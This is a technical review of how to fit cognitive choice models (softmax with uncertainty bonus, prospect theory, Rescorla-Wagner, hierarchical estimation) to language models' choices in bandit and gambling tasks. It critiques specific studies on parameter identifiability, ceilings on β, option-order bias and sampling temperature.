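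Because β multiplies everything in the brackets, the choices determine the product βφ more directly than φ itself. Suppose a change of context halves β, but uncertainty still has the same pull on choices. The product stays the same, so the fitted φ doubles. A tester who looked only at φ would report a jump in directed exploration. Reporting βφ next to φ guards against this. (β also depends on the units of the payoffs, which becomes important when stakes change.)

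### Relative and total uncertainty

The softmax rule assumes that an agent is equally noisy whether it knows a lot about the arms or almost nothing. The psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed a rule for two arms that drops this assumption:

P(arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

Φ (capital phi, unrelated to the bonus φ) is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. V is the difference between the two estimates, Q₁ − Q₂. RU is relative uncertainty, S₁ − S₂, and TU is total uncertainty, the square root of S₁² + S₂². The weight w₂ has the same role as φ. The weight w₃ makes choices noisier when the agent knows little about either arm.

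When w₁ and w₂ are 0 and w₃ is 1, the rule describes Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. In the example above, V is 2 and TU is 6.3, so a Thompson sampling agent picks the first arm 62% of the time. If S were 1 for both arms, it would pick that arm 92% of the time. A softmax model would get both situations wrong because it would have to fit them with one β.

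Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, show how an experiment can separate these weights. They told 31 people whether each of two slot machines was "safe", always paying the same amount, or "risky", paying variable amounts. If only one machine is risky, moving it from the first position to the second reverses the relative uncertainty but leaves the total unchanged, which should shift the choice curve sideways if w₂ is positive. Replacing two safe machines with two risky ones raises the total uncertainty but leaves the relative uncertainty unchanged, which should flatten the curve if w₃ is positive.

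The sideways shift was clear (p = 0.000005). The flattening was in the expected direction but weak (p = 0.07), although all three weights were above zero in a fit to every individual choice. Tomov and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, use "random" for the noise that grows with total uncertainty. Their design is limited as a measure of risk attitude. A risky machine's payoffs still vary after the player has learned its average, so a player who likes variable payoffs would produce the same sideways shift as one who seeks information.

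### A model for stated odds

A model of choices between lotteries with stated odds needs no learning rule. The usual model has four parameters and comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people depart from maximising expected payoff.

- **Curvature (a)** converts payoffs into subjective value. A gain of x is worth x^a, so a below 1 means that each extra point adds less than the one before.
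- **Loss aversion (λ)** multiplies losses, so a loss of x is worth −λx^a. If λ is 2 and a is 1, a loss of 100 cancels out a gain of 200.
- **Probability weighting (γ)** replaces the stated probability p with a decision weight, w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). When γ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should.
- **Choice noise (β)** works as in the bandit model. The agent picks lottery A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B))), where U is the weighted value of each lottery.

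The earlier example of an agent that values an even chance of 100 points at a sure 40 gave a curvature of 0.76, assuming that the agent did not distort probabilities. But an agent with no curvature (a = 1) and γ = 0.57 gives an even chance a weight of only 0.40, so it also switches at 40. A lottery with different odds distinguishes the two agents. For a 10% chance of 100 points, the agent with curved values switches at about 5, while the agent that distorts probabilities switches at about 19. Estimating a therefore requires either lotteries that cover a range of probabilities or an explicit assumption that γ is 1.

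Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) ran into a related problem in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which compared 20 language models with 360 people. All their lotteries involved either only gains or only losses. In a lottery with only losses, λ multiplies every value, so choices depend on β and λ only through their product, and the two can't be estimated separately. Ge and colleagues therefore replaced them with one β for gains and another for losses. They fitted the model separately to choices based on stated odds and choices based on lists of past payoffs, but measured the effects of option order and of asking for an explanation only through choice rates.

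Switching from the standard version to the one with two β's raised the estimated curvature for people from 0.04, which means extreme risk aversion, to 0.87, which is close to risk neutrality. The two versions fitted the data about equally well.

Ge and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the confusion between λ and β. But for lotteries with only gains or only losses, the two versions are the same model in different notation, since β for losses is βλ. A more likely cause is that many combinations of parameters fit the data almost equally well, and the computer search ended at different ones. The four parameters had to be estimated from only six distinct questions with stated odds, made up of three pairs of lotteries, each in a gain and a loss form. Ge and colleagues advise relying on broad comparisons rather than the exact values. Estimating loss aversion properly requires lotteries that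 mix gains and losses.

### Finding the parameters

To fit a bandit model, a computer replays each run and asks how probable the agent's actual choices were.

1. It gives every arm the same starting Q and S.
2. Before each choice, it uses trial values of β, φ and ρ to calculate the probability of the arm the agent really chose.
3. It updates that arm with the reward the agent really received, then moves on to the next choice.
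4. At the end it adds up the logarithms of all these probabilities. The total is the log-likelihood, and the best-fitting parameters are the ones that make it highest.

Suppose an agent faces each column of the table above 100 times and picks the first arm 55, 65 and 73 times. The log-likelihood is about −192 for β = 0.3 and φ = 0.33, and about −201 for β = 0.1 and φ = 0. The gap of about 9 means the choices are nearly 8,000 times as probable with the bonus as without it, although the first column alone could not distinguish the two settings.

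Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain that this search can stop at a local peak, where every small change makes the fit worse but a distant combination of parameter values would fit better. The standard precaution is to start the search from many points, and Ge and colleagues used at least 20 for each fit. An estimate that lands exactly on a limit set by the tester is often a warning sign of a failed search.

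Language models hit such limits easily because their choices can be very consistent. If one arm leads by 10 points, an agent with β = 1 picks it 99.995% of the time, and raising β to 5 or 50 makes no visible difference. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fits a Rescorla-Wagner model to language models' choices and reports that β was at its ceiling under nearly all settings. The learning rate was highly reliable, but the reliability of β was about zero because β hardly varied. A change of context could make such an agent much stricter or somewhat looser about picking the better arm without changing the fitted β. Using payoffs with smaller gaps solves this problem, because the agent then sometimes picks the worse arm.

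### Pooling runs

One run may contain too few informative choices to estimate three parameters, so fitting each run separately can give erratic values. Pooling all runs ignores any differences between them. Hierarchical Bayesian estimation is a compromise between the two. It assumes that each run has its own β, φ and ρ, drawn from a group distribution, and it estimates these values together with the group's mean and spread. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, and ends with a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is given the data.

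Combining a run's own estimate with the distribution of estimates across the group moves unusual values toward the group mean. For example, if a run's data alone give φ = 4 with a standard error of 2, and the group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate for that run is 1.6. The estimate moves closer to the group mean when the run is noisier or the group varies less.

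Zhang and colleagues treated each repetition with a given language model and prompt like one person in a group. They used very broad priors for the group means and estimated the posterior by random sampling, running four chains of 1,000 steps and discarding the first 500 of each.

But repeated runs of one model vary much less than people do. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), the estimated variance between runs was close to zero for every group of language-model agents. The broad priors used for people gave unstable estimates for these groups, so the researchers used a more informative prior for the group mean. Anyone who borrows a hierarchical model from human research should check whether the results depend on the priors.

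When variance between runs is low, all runs also have practically the same estimated φ, so correlating those values with behaviour in another task is pointless. If the standard deviation in the example above were 0.1 instead of 1, the combined estimate for the unusual run would be 1.01. Even a narrow interval for the group mean describes only one model with one prompt.

### Comparing models and recovering known values

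Adding a parameter nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, even if the parameter only captures accidents in that data. To compare models fairly, a tester predicts choices that played no part in the fit. Zhang and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets one participant or run aside, fits the model to the others and scores its predictions for the missing one. (They used a statistical approximation that avoids refitting the model every time.)

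The score is the average log probability that the model gave to the actual choices. For people in the two-armed task, it was −0.393 with β alone, −0.335 with φ and ρ added, and −0.329 with Gershman's rule. This means the typical probability of the actual choice rose from 68% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. For o3-mini with extensive reasoning, the same steps raised it from 70% to 84%. For GPT-4o-mini without reasoning, the extra parameters made little difference. No single rule predicted every agent best, but Zhang and colleagues still compared agents using the softmax rule with all three parameters. This is convenient, but it means φ comes from a model that suits some agents better than others.

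A good score doesn't show that the estimated parameters are right, so testers also run a parameter recovery test. They simulate agents with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and check whether the estimates match the known values. Wilson and Collins did this for a Rescorla-Wagner agent making 1,000 choices between two arms, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 20% and 80%. The fit recovered β well when its true value was between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both β and the learning rate were less accurate.

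Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 agents playing 300 rounds of the drifting four-armed bandit, using the group values they had estimated for people. Fitting the model to the simulated choices recovered nearly the same values.

| Group average | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature (β) | 0.168 | 0.171 |
| Uncertainty bonus (φ) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Perseveration (ρ) | 5.450 | 5.412 |

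This test shows that the method can work for agents that resemble people. It included no agents like the language models in the same task, which all had a negative φ and, in most cases, a much lower β. Wilson and Collins advise simulating the range of parameter values that the real fits produced. The test also used 100 agents, whereas Zhang and colleagues had only 15 runs of each language model in this task, which makes the uncertainty about a group average about two and a half times as large. Finally, the test covered only group averages and spreads, so it doesn't show how well the method recovers the parameters of a single run.

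The reported 90% interval for the average φ also looks too narrow, though the recovered average itself may well be fine. The interval runs from 0.83 to 0.91, a width of 0.08. But the simulated agents' φ values had a standard deviation of 0.85, so with 100 agents the interval should be at least 0.28 wide, even if the tester knew each agent's φ exactly.

The most useful recovery test for a context shift simulates two groups, one with the baseline parameters and one with a shift of the size worth detecting. The tester fits both and counts how often the analysis finds the difference. It also helps to shift β alone and check whether the fit shows an apparent shift in φ. Wilson and Collins recommend a related check for correlations between recovered parameters, because parameters that were independent in the simulation but are correlated after fitting are trading off against each other.

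### When a model built for people meets a language model

All these tests assume that the agent chooses roughly as the formula describes. Psychologists developed these formulas for people. A language model might choose quite differently, for example by copying a pattern from the history or favouring a label, and the fit would still produce values for β and φ.

Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, used simulated learners to show how misleading this can be. Some of the learners raised their learning rate after a surprising result and lowered it when things were stable. A model with a fixed learning rate, fitted to these learners, overestimated the learning rate and underestimated β, so they seemed to explore at random more than they did. A model with an optimally adaptive rate also underestimated β when fitted to learners whose rate was fixed. The Kalman filter is also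 adaptive, so fitting it to a language model that learns at a fixed rate could make the language model look noisier than it is.

Standard checks did not reveal the problem. The misleading fits beat a model of random choice, and their confidence intervals looked normal. Nassar and Gold consider β especially vulnerable because it absorbs any variation that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. If an emotional message changes how an agent learns, that change may show up in the fit as a change in random exploration.

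Zhang and colleagues accept that the formula may not describe how a language model works. They treat the fit as a projection, meaning that the parameters describe whichever of a set of interpretable patterns best matches the agent's behaviour. To show that such a match is informative, they fitted the choice model to algorithms whose exploration settings they knew.

One of these was ε-greedy, which picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the arm with the highest average so far. They varied ε from 0 to 0.9 in a two-armed task of 300 rounds with fixed payoffs. The fitted β fell with each increase in ε, as it should when an agent explores more at random. They also varied the constant c that sets the size of UCB's bonus for rarely tried arms. The fitted φ was positive at every value of c, and β fell as c rose.

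So the parameters respond to the algorithms' true settings. But a useful measure of random exploration should respond to random exploration and little else, and the test gives much weaker evidence that this one does. The results for ε-greedy show the problem most clearly, because it ignores uncertainty and should therefore have a φ of zero.

| Share of random picks (ε) | Fitted β | Fitted φ | Product βφ |
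|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | 3.3 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −4.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.082 | −4.0 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | −0.7 | −0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.037 | 4.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 27.1 | 0.32 |

A tester who knew only the fitted φ would conclude that the algorithm avoids the unknown at ε = 0.1 and strongly seeks it at ε = 0.9. Dividing by a tiny β explains why φ is so large at ε = 0.9, but not why the product βφ also changes sign. Most of the fall in the fitted β comes between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1, so the size of a shift in β is a poor guide to how much an agent's exploration has changed.

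The mismatch probably comes from how the noise depends on the gap between the arms. With two arms and ε = 0.1, ε-greedy picks the arm with the lower average 5% of the time, whether that arm is behind by 2 points or by 20. A softmax agent makes big mistakes much less often than small ones. To pick the worse arm 5% of the time, it needs a β of about 1.5 when the gap is 2 points and 0.15 when the gap is 20. No single β fits both gaps, so the estimates of the other parameters shift to partly compensate.

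With UCB, an increase in directed exploration can look like an increase in random exploration. A larger c increases the bonus for uncertainty, which is directed exploration by definition, but the trend Zhang and colleagues report is in β. In the drifting task, the fitted φ for UCB had the wrong sign, as described earlier. Their results for ε-greedy in that task are also inconsistent, with a φ of −0.84 in one table and −7.77 in another.

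Model comparison does not detect these errors. In the ten-round version of the two-armed task, adding φ to the model improved the predictions for ε-greedy, which has no uncertainty bonus, from −0.250 to −0.229. It made almost no difference for UCB, which has one (−0.116 against −0.115). How much a parameter improves predictions is evidently not a reliable guide to whether it describes something the agent does.

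Zhang and colleagues' reply therefore supports using β as a rough index of how loosely an agent follows its estimates, but gives much less support for using φ to measure directed exploration. It also can't show what the parameters mean for language models, which may depart from the formula in ways that none of these algorithms do.

### Better models and more direct evidence

Some of these problems have practical remedies. For noise that ignores the size of the gap, *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* uses a choice rule with a separate term for it:

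P(arm) = (1 − ε) × (softmax probability) + ε / (number of arms)

This would suit ε-greedy almost perfectly, and it would keep an agent's occasional arbitrary picks from lowering the estimate of β, but it wouldn't show why the agent made them. Ostwald and colleagues distinguish random exploration, which is part of the decision, from noise that enters after the decision. If a language model reasons its way to machine 2 and then outputs "1", the error is post-decision noise. It looks the same as deliberate exploration in the list of choices, though the model's written reasoning, if there is any, may reveal it.

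A tester can also simulate new runs from the fitted parameters and compare them with the real ones. If the real agent permanently abandons the best arm in a third of its runs and the simulated agents almost never do, the choice model is missing something important, even if its score is good. Nassar and Gold recommend tasks in which participants report their estimates directly. This is easy with a language model, because the prompt can ask what reward it expects from each arm. Asking may change how the agent chooses, so it is best to ask in a separate copy of the conversation and continue the original run without the question.

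In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) built a task and a choice model for both people and language models. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. Players test buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then name the one they think is biased. Only the final answer counts, so the researchers can score how well players gather evidence separately from how well they use it, without fitting a model. They compared 46 people with a wide range of language models and varied how much the language models reasoned, but not the wording, stakes or emotional context.

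Longer reasoning mainly helped the models use the evidence they had gathered. Across eight models, it reduced losses from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor testing by only 3.0. The choice model fitted to their games has parameters for forgetting early evidence, relying too heavily on it, favouring particular buttons and failing to notice when a button is unavailable. In a standard bandit fit, most of these effects would probably show up in β. Games simulated from the fitted parameters closely matched the real ones.

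Guiomar and colleagues also found that the internal activity of one open model, gpt-oss-20b, tracked the round-by-round beliefs predicted by the fitted choice model. This evidence is correlational, but it comes from a source other than the choices themselves. It does not apply to φ, since their task never gives an agent a reason to pick a button just because it knows little about it. The best button to test is always the one that currently seems most likely to be biased.

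## Measuring the baseline before changing the context

A shift is the difference between two estimates, so any error in the baseline carries over into the shift. The baseline is the set of parameters an agent has under a neutral prompt, before the tester adds an anxious manager or raises the stakes. Most studies that fit exploration parameters to language models have measured only the baseline. Their results indicate ordinary values and show how a baseline can look very precise even when it can't be used to detect a shift.

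### Exploration with thinking on and off

Zhang and colleagues compared six language models with 45 people in a ten-round two-armed task and 31 people in a 300-round drifting four-armed task. They ran each combination of model and prompt 300 times on the first task and 15 times on the second. In the thinking condition, the three basic models got a prompt that invited them to think out loud, o3-mini used high instead of low built-in reasoning, and Gemini-2.5-Flash had its built-in reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons, so it had no condition without thinking.

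| Two-armed task | β, thinking off or low | β, thinking on or high | φ, thinking off or low | φ, thinking on or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.26 | 0.11 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.26 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.22 | 2.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.38 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 2.56 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | n/a | 0.59 | n/a | 3.61 |

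People had a β of 0.44 and a φ of 1.08. Thinking raised φ in all five pairs, and it also raised β, which by definition means less random exploration. Zhang and colleagues write that o3-mini's random exploration fell below the human level with high thinking, but its β of 0.42 is slightly lower than the human value, so if anything it explored randomly slightly more than people did. The increase in β is less certain than the increase in φ. It is clear for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but for the other three it is only one to two times its standard error.

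The extra exploration often didn't improve results in such a short game. Regret rose with thinking in three of the five pairs, and for DeepSeek-V3 it went from 10.9 to 16.6 points. In the 300-round task, regret fell in all five.

Thinking did not turn any of the negative φ values in that longer task positive. GPT-4o-mini's φ fell from −8.0 to −10.5, but its β halved, so the product βφ went from −0.75 to −0.46. The product also moved towards zero in the other four pairs, so thinking seems to weaken the apparent avoidance of the unknown without reversing it. For people, the product was about +0.15.

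This is probably not avoidance of the unknown. When Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote out its reasoning, its final regret was 1,504, almost the same as the human 1,509, even though its φ was −2.8 and the human φ was 0.9. The rate at which the language models picked the best-looking arm also peaked around round 50, as UCB's did, while people's rate stayed fairly steady. Zhang and colleagues interpret this peak as a sign that the models initially treated payoffs as fixed, which would make φ hard to interpret for the reasons given earlier.

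Comparisons with people also depend on which choice model the tester fits. In the four-armed task, people had a β of 0.168 under the full model with φ and ρ, and every language model had a lower one, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language models explored more at random. Their fits with β alone give the opposite ranking for the thinking models:

| Four-armed task | β fitted alone | β fitted with φ and ρ |
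|---|---|---|
| People | 0.161 | 0.168 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.243 | 0.103 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, thinking on | 0.223 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.257 | 0.135 |

Both columns come from the same choices. The full model probably attributes much of the language models' preference for familiar arms to a strongly negative φ, which leaves less for β to explain. The human φ also depends on which parameters the model includes. It was 0.16 without ρ, about the size of its uncertainty, and 0.88 with ρ. It's therefore worth fitting a baseline with at least two choice models and distrusting any conclusion that only one supports.

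A single β can also combine two abilities that reasoning affects differently. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) gives fitted values for the four-button task of Guiomar and colleagues, with one strictness parameter for choosing which button to test and another for the final answer. With more reasoning, most models followed the evidence much more strictly in their final answers and weighed early and late evidence more evenly. But they still followed the evidence less closely than people did when choosing which button to test. The best model, GPT-5-mini, named the biased button about as often as the average person, in roughly 61% of games.

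### When β sits at its limit

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* also studies unmanipulated agents. Haomiaomiao Wang, Tomás Ward and Lili Zhang had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between Planet X and Planet Y to look for gold coins. In one condition, both planets paid off 25% of the time. In the other, X paid off 75% of the time and Y 25%. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 trials per condition under each of four sampling settings.

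The agents rarely switched. With equal payoffs and the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The fitted learning rates were low, from 0.09 to 0.22 with equal payoffs and from 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. The researchers limited β to between 0 and 5, and with equal payoffs every group estimate was between 4.998 and 5.

Whether a β of 5 is high depends on how the fit coded a win. The prompt describes a win as 100 coins, the reported totals count it as 1, and the paper does not state which value the fit used, but it was almost certainly 1. If it had been 100, the two planets' values would often have differed by about 25, and a β of 0.14 would have been enough to make an agent repeat its choice 97% of the time, so nothing would have pushed β up to 5.

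If a win counts as 1, the limit is too low for these agents:

1. An agent that has stayed on one planet for a while values it at about 0.25. If it has never tried the other planet, that one is still at its starting value of 0.
2. With a gap of 0.25 and a β of 5, the chance of staying is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.25)), or 78%.
3. DeepSeek stayed after 97% of losses. To match that with the same gap, β would have to be about 14. For GPT-4.1 it would have to be about 9.

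So a β of 5 may only be the closest the fit could get. The agents might follow their estimates very strictly, with a β far above 5. Or they might tend to repeat their last choice regardless of the reward, which this model cannot represent because it has no ρ. Before the first win, both planets have a value of 0, so the model predicts a 50% chance of switching at any β.

The researchers call the ceiling "genuine over-determinism" and reject the idea that the boundary distorted the estimates. The agents' choices were extremely consistent, but β measures how strictly choices follow *value*, and an agent that repeats itself out of habit is just as consistent. Near the end of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that adding perseveration to the model might show that the model itself caused the ceiling.

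This ceiling could hide even a large shift. Suppose an anxious message made DeepSeek as ready to switch as GPT-4.1. Its rate of switching after losses would triple, but the fitted value would be 5 both before and after the message, with a very narrow interval each time. The tester would confidently report no effect, even though a plain count of switches would show one.

### A higher limit and a different model

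In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, the same three researchers (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) then tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a task in which the better planet changes. Each model completed 200 runs of 250 trials per condition. One planet paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, or both paid off 50% of the time. The odds changed once the agent had chosen the target planet in 7 of its last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if it hadn't. The changes followed a fixed cycle in one condition and a random order in the other. Unlike the bandit prompts of Zhang and colleagues, this prompt warned the agent that the better planet could change.

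| Agent | Switched after a loss, fixed cycle | Switched after a loss, random order | Trials spent on the old best planet after a reversal, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 27.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.5% | 21.0% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 20.9% | 10.9 |

People switched after about half of their losses and left the old planet after about three trials. No set of odds lasted longer than 16 trials, so DeepSeek-V3.2 must often have failed to switch before the odds changed again. All three models stayed with the same planet after more than 93% of wins.

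A simple model with separate learning rates for wins and losses gave fitted β values from 3.3 to 8.5. This fit coded a win as +1 and a loss as −1, which makes the gaps between values twice as large as with 1 and 0. In the earlier study's units, the estimates are about 7 to 17, all above the old limit of 5. The models and the task are different, but this is good reason to think the earlier limit was too low.

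Wang and colleagues also fitted a model in which the agent updates the values of both planets after each trial, assuming the unchosen planet would have given the opposite result. A parameter κ sets the strength of the update to the unchosen planet. After a first win, the gap between the planets' values is 1 + κ times as large as in the model without κ, so a lower β can explain why the agent stays. GPT-5.2's β in the fixed cycle fell from 5.9 to 3.3 when they added κ.

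The choice between these two models can determine whether a shift appears at all. When DeepSeek-V3.2 went from the fixed cycle to the random order, β rose from 3.3 to 7.5 in the simple model but only from 2.46 to 2.50 in the model with κ. A tester with only the simple model would report that unpredictability had more than doubled the agent's strictness. Wang and colleagues warn that β can absorb whatever structure the model leaves out, and neither of their models includes perseveration.

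### Baselines for risk attitude

A baseline can mislead even when the odds are stated and the player doesn't have to learn them. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, 120 people and five language models played 64 rounds of the Cambridge Gambling Task. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, guesses the colour of the box that hides a coin and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score on the guess.

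The models nearly always guessed the majority colour, but their bets barely changed with the odds. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whether the split was 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%, with some increase at the best odds. People bet around 25% when the odds were close and much more when they were good. In the fitted model, GPT-4o and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, and the other three were strongly risk-seeking.

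"Risk-seeking" is a questionable label for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. An agent that cares only about its average score should bet the maximum of 95% at all of these odds, because every point it bets on the majority colour raises that average. Bets of 90% are close to that. The maximum bet is also a limit like the one on β, since risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents will both bet 95%.

Flat bets in the middle of the range are even harder to interpret. An agent that values its score logarithmically, a standard form of risk aversion, does best by betting a fraction 2p − 1 of its score, where p is the chance of being right. That is 20% at 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1. Always betting half is too much in the first case and too little in the second, so logarithmic valuation doesn't explain it. Other fixed amounts of risk aversion don't either, because they also imply larger bets at better odds. The fitted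 model could account for flat bets by assuming that the agent misjudges the odds, and all five language models did show more probability distortion than people. But a habitual bet size would produce the same pattern. Asking the agent to state the odds in a separate copy of the conversation would help distinguish the two explanations.

The St. Petersburg game is an even clearer case. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet people typically offer only a small amount to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. Twenty-six of them gave a finite amount at a sampling temperature of 0.7,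 and the median was $10, which looks like ordinary human caution.

They then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the average prize to $21. The limited game never pays more than the original and occasionally pays less, so a consistent agent should not offer more for it. But 26 of the 28 models now bid $21, matching the average prize.

If we ignore the agent's other wealth, a bid of $10 in the original game implies a utility curvature a of about 0.78. An agent with that curvature should bid about $9.50 in the limited game. A bid of $21 there implies an a of 1, which means no risk aversion. The models apparently calculated an average when there was one to calculate and otherwise named a number that sounded reasonable. A tester who measured a only in the original game would have a repeatable, human-looking baseline that failed on the next question. Huang and colleagues had no matched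 human group and judged what counts as human-like from earlier research, but the inconsistency between the two bids doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Repeating the measurement

Repeatability in people usually means that the same individuals score high or low when measured twice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.57 between people's answers to a risk question six months apart, and an average of 0.68 for stated willingness to take risks. Repeated runs of one language model are not individuals and have no ranking to preserve, so repeatability for a model means that a new batch of runs gives the same group average.

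By that standard the bandit estimates look fairly good. In the four-armed fits of Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation of φ between runs of the same language model was between 0.08 and 0.31, compared with 0.85 between people. For Gemini-2.5-Flash with thinking, the average φ was −2.93 with a standard error of 0.21. The averages of two such batches of runs should therefore differ by less than about 0.6 in 95% of cases. A larger difference would suggest a cause other than chance, perhaps a change in the model the provider serves under that name. However, every run used one of only three prepared reward sequences, and new sequences might well give a different average.

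For newer models, the available measurements are mostly about risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates each model's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the model treats as equal to a gamble, by offering guaranteed amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. If a model would switch between the gamble and the guaranteed amount outside this range, its estimate falls at one of the limits. The paper reports the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same prompt, and the largest gap between results after changing prompt details that shouldn't affect a real risk preference. Across model generations, the larger model families were consistently more stable.

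The largest gap between prompt versions grows with the number of versions, even when the versions make no difference. With five versions and only random variation, it averages about 2.3 times the standard deviation of a single measurement. Only a gap well above that shows that the prompt mattered.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) records both how risky a model considers a situation and what it decides, which helps separate variation in beliefs from variation in preferences. Over 30 repeats of each condition, most models' answers formed tight clusters. Grok 4's decisions varied more in two of the three tasks, even when its estimates of the risk were similar, so unstable preferences explain the variation better than unstable beliefs. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) tested 29 models at up to three reasoning levels each and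 found signs that models which reason more have more coherent risk preferences. If so, a baseline taken at one reasoning level may not hold at another.

### Option order

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, the models almost always chose Planet X on the first trial, and X was also the better planet whenever the payoffs differed. An agent that always chose X would have collected 75 rewards on average, and the best totals quoted for the three models were between 72.7 and 74.2. High scores when the payoffs differed are therefore weak evidence of learning.

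When the payoffs are equal, averages across runs can hide strong preferences within individual runs. At one setting, DeepSeek's choices averaged 50% for each planet across all runs, which looks unbiased. But at the strictest setting, DeepSeek chose one planet at least four-fifths of the time in 97% of its runs. An early preference, reinforced by a lucky win or two, had lasted for the whole run.

Researchers disagree about what causes such preferences. In this study X was always the first option, so either its position or its label could be responsible. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separates the two in a task where models pick the right answer from a long list. The models still favoured early positions when the numbering ran backwards, so position mattered more than the label in that task, and the effect grew as the list got longer. But *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites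 experiments in which the label mattered more, and others in which models favoured the last option. Position bias may also often be small. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), it was low for most language models when lists were randomly ordered, and higher for people.

Position bias differs between models and tasks, so a tester has to measure it for the agent at hand. Shuffling the options isn't enough, because that turns the bias into noise. Suppose an agent picks the better arm 95% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. The average over both orders is 80%, and a choice model without a position term will fit a β that matches this average. Fitting the same choices with a position term gives an estimate of about 86% for how often the agent would pick the better arm if position had no effect.

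Before their main experiment, Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the two planets and tried the letter pairs X/Y and W/L as labels. They settled on E and V because these were less sensitive to order. The learning curves were similar in every version. This was a sensible precaution, but they compared only choice patterns and didn't fit β or the learning rates separately for each version.

In Zhang and colleagues' four-armed task, the prompt lists the arms from the lowest starting mean to the highest, so a model that favours early options begins with the worst ones. Assigning the starting means to the arms at random would avoid this.

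### Sampling temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the sampling temperature T controls how strictly it picks the token with the highest one. If the model must answer with a single letter, and X's score is higher than Y's by g, then

P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

This is the same curve as the softmax rule in the choice model. If g is proportional to the difference in estimated value, doubling T halves the fitted β. In that case, a tester who changes the temperature along with the context will measure a shift in "random exploration" that the context did not cause.

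Raising T often has no visible effect because g is so large. With a gap of 12, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of X from nearly 100% to 99.8%. With a gap of 2, the chance falls from 88% to 73%. This may be why the models in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* reacted so differently. With unequal payoffs and a temperature of 2, DeepSeek's β stayed at 4.99, but Gemini-2.5's fell to 0.93. Gemini switched after 51% of losses, and its total reward fell from 74 at the strictest setting to 50. The researchers attribute the lower total to invalid answers, which made up about 2% of its output. But two invalid answers in a hundred trials can directly remove at most two rewards, so Gemini's choices must have changed as well.

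The four sampling settings also give fewer than four distinct conditions. Two of them used a top-p of 0.5, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 50%. With only two possible answers, the likelier one always reaches 50% by itself, so temperature 1 with this top-p gives practically the same choices as temperature 0, unless the model puts a lot of probability on tokens other than X and Y.

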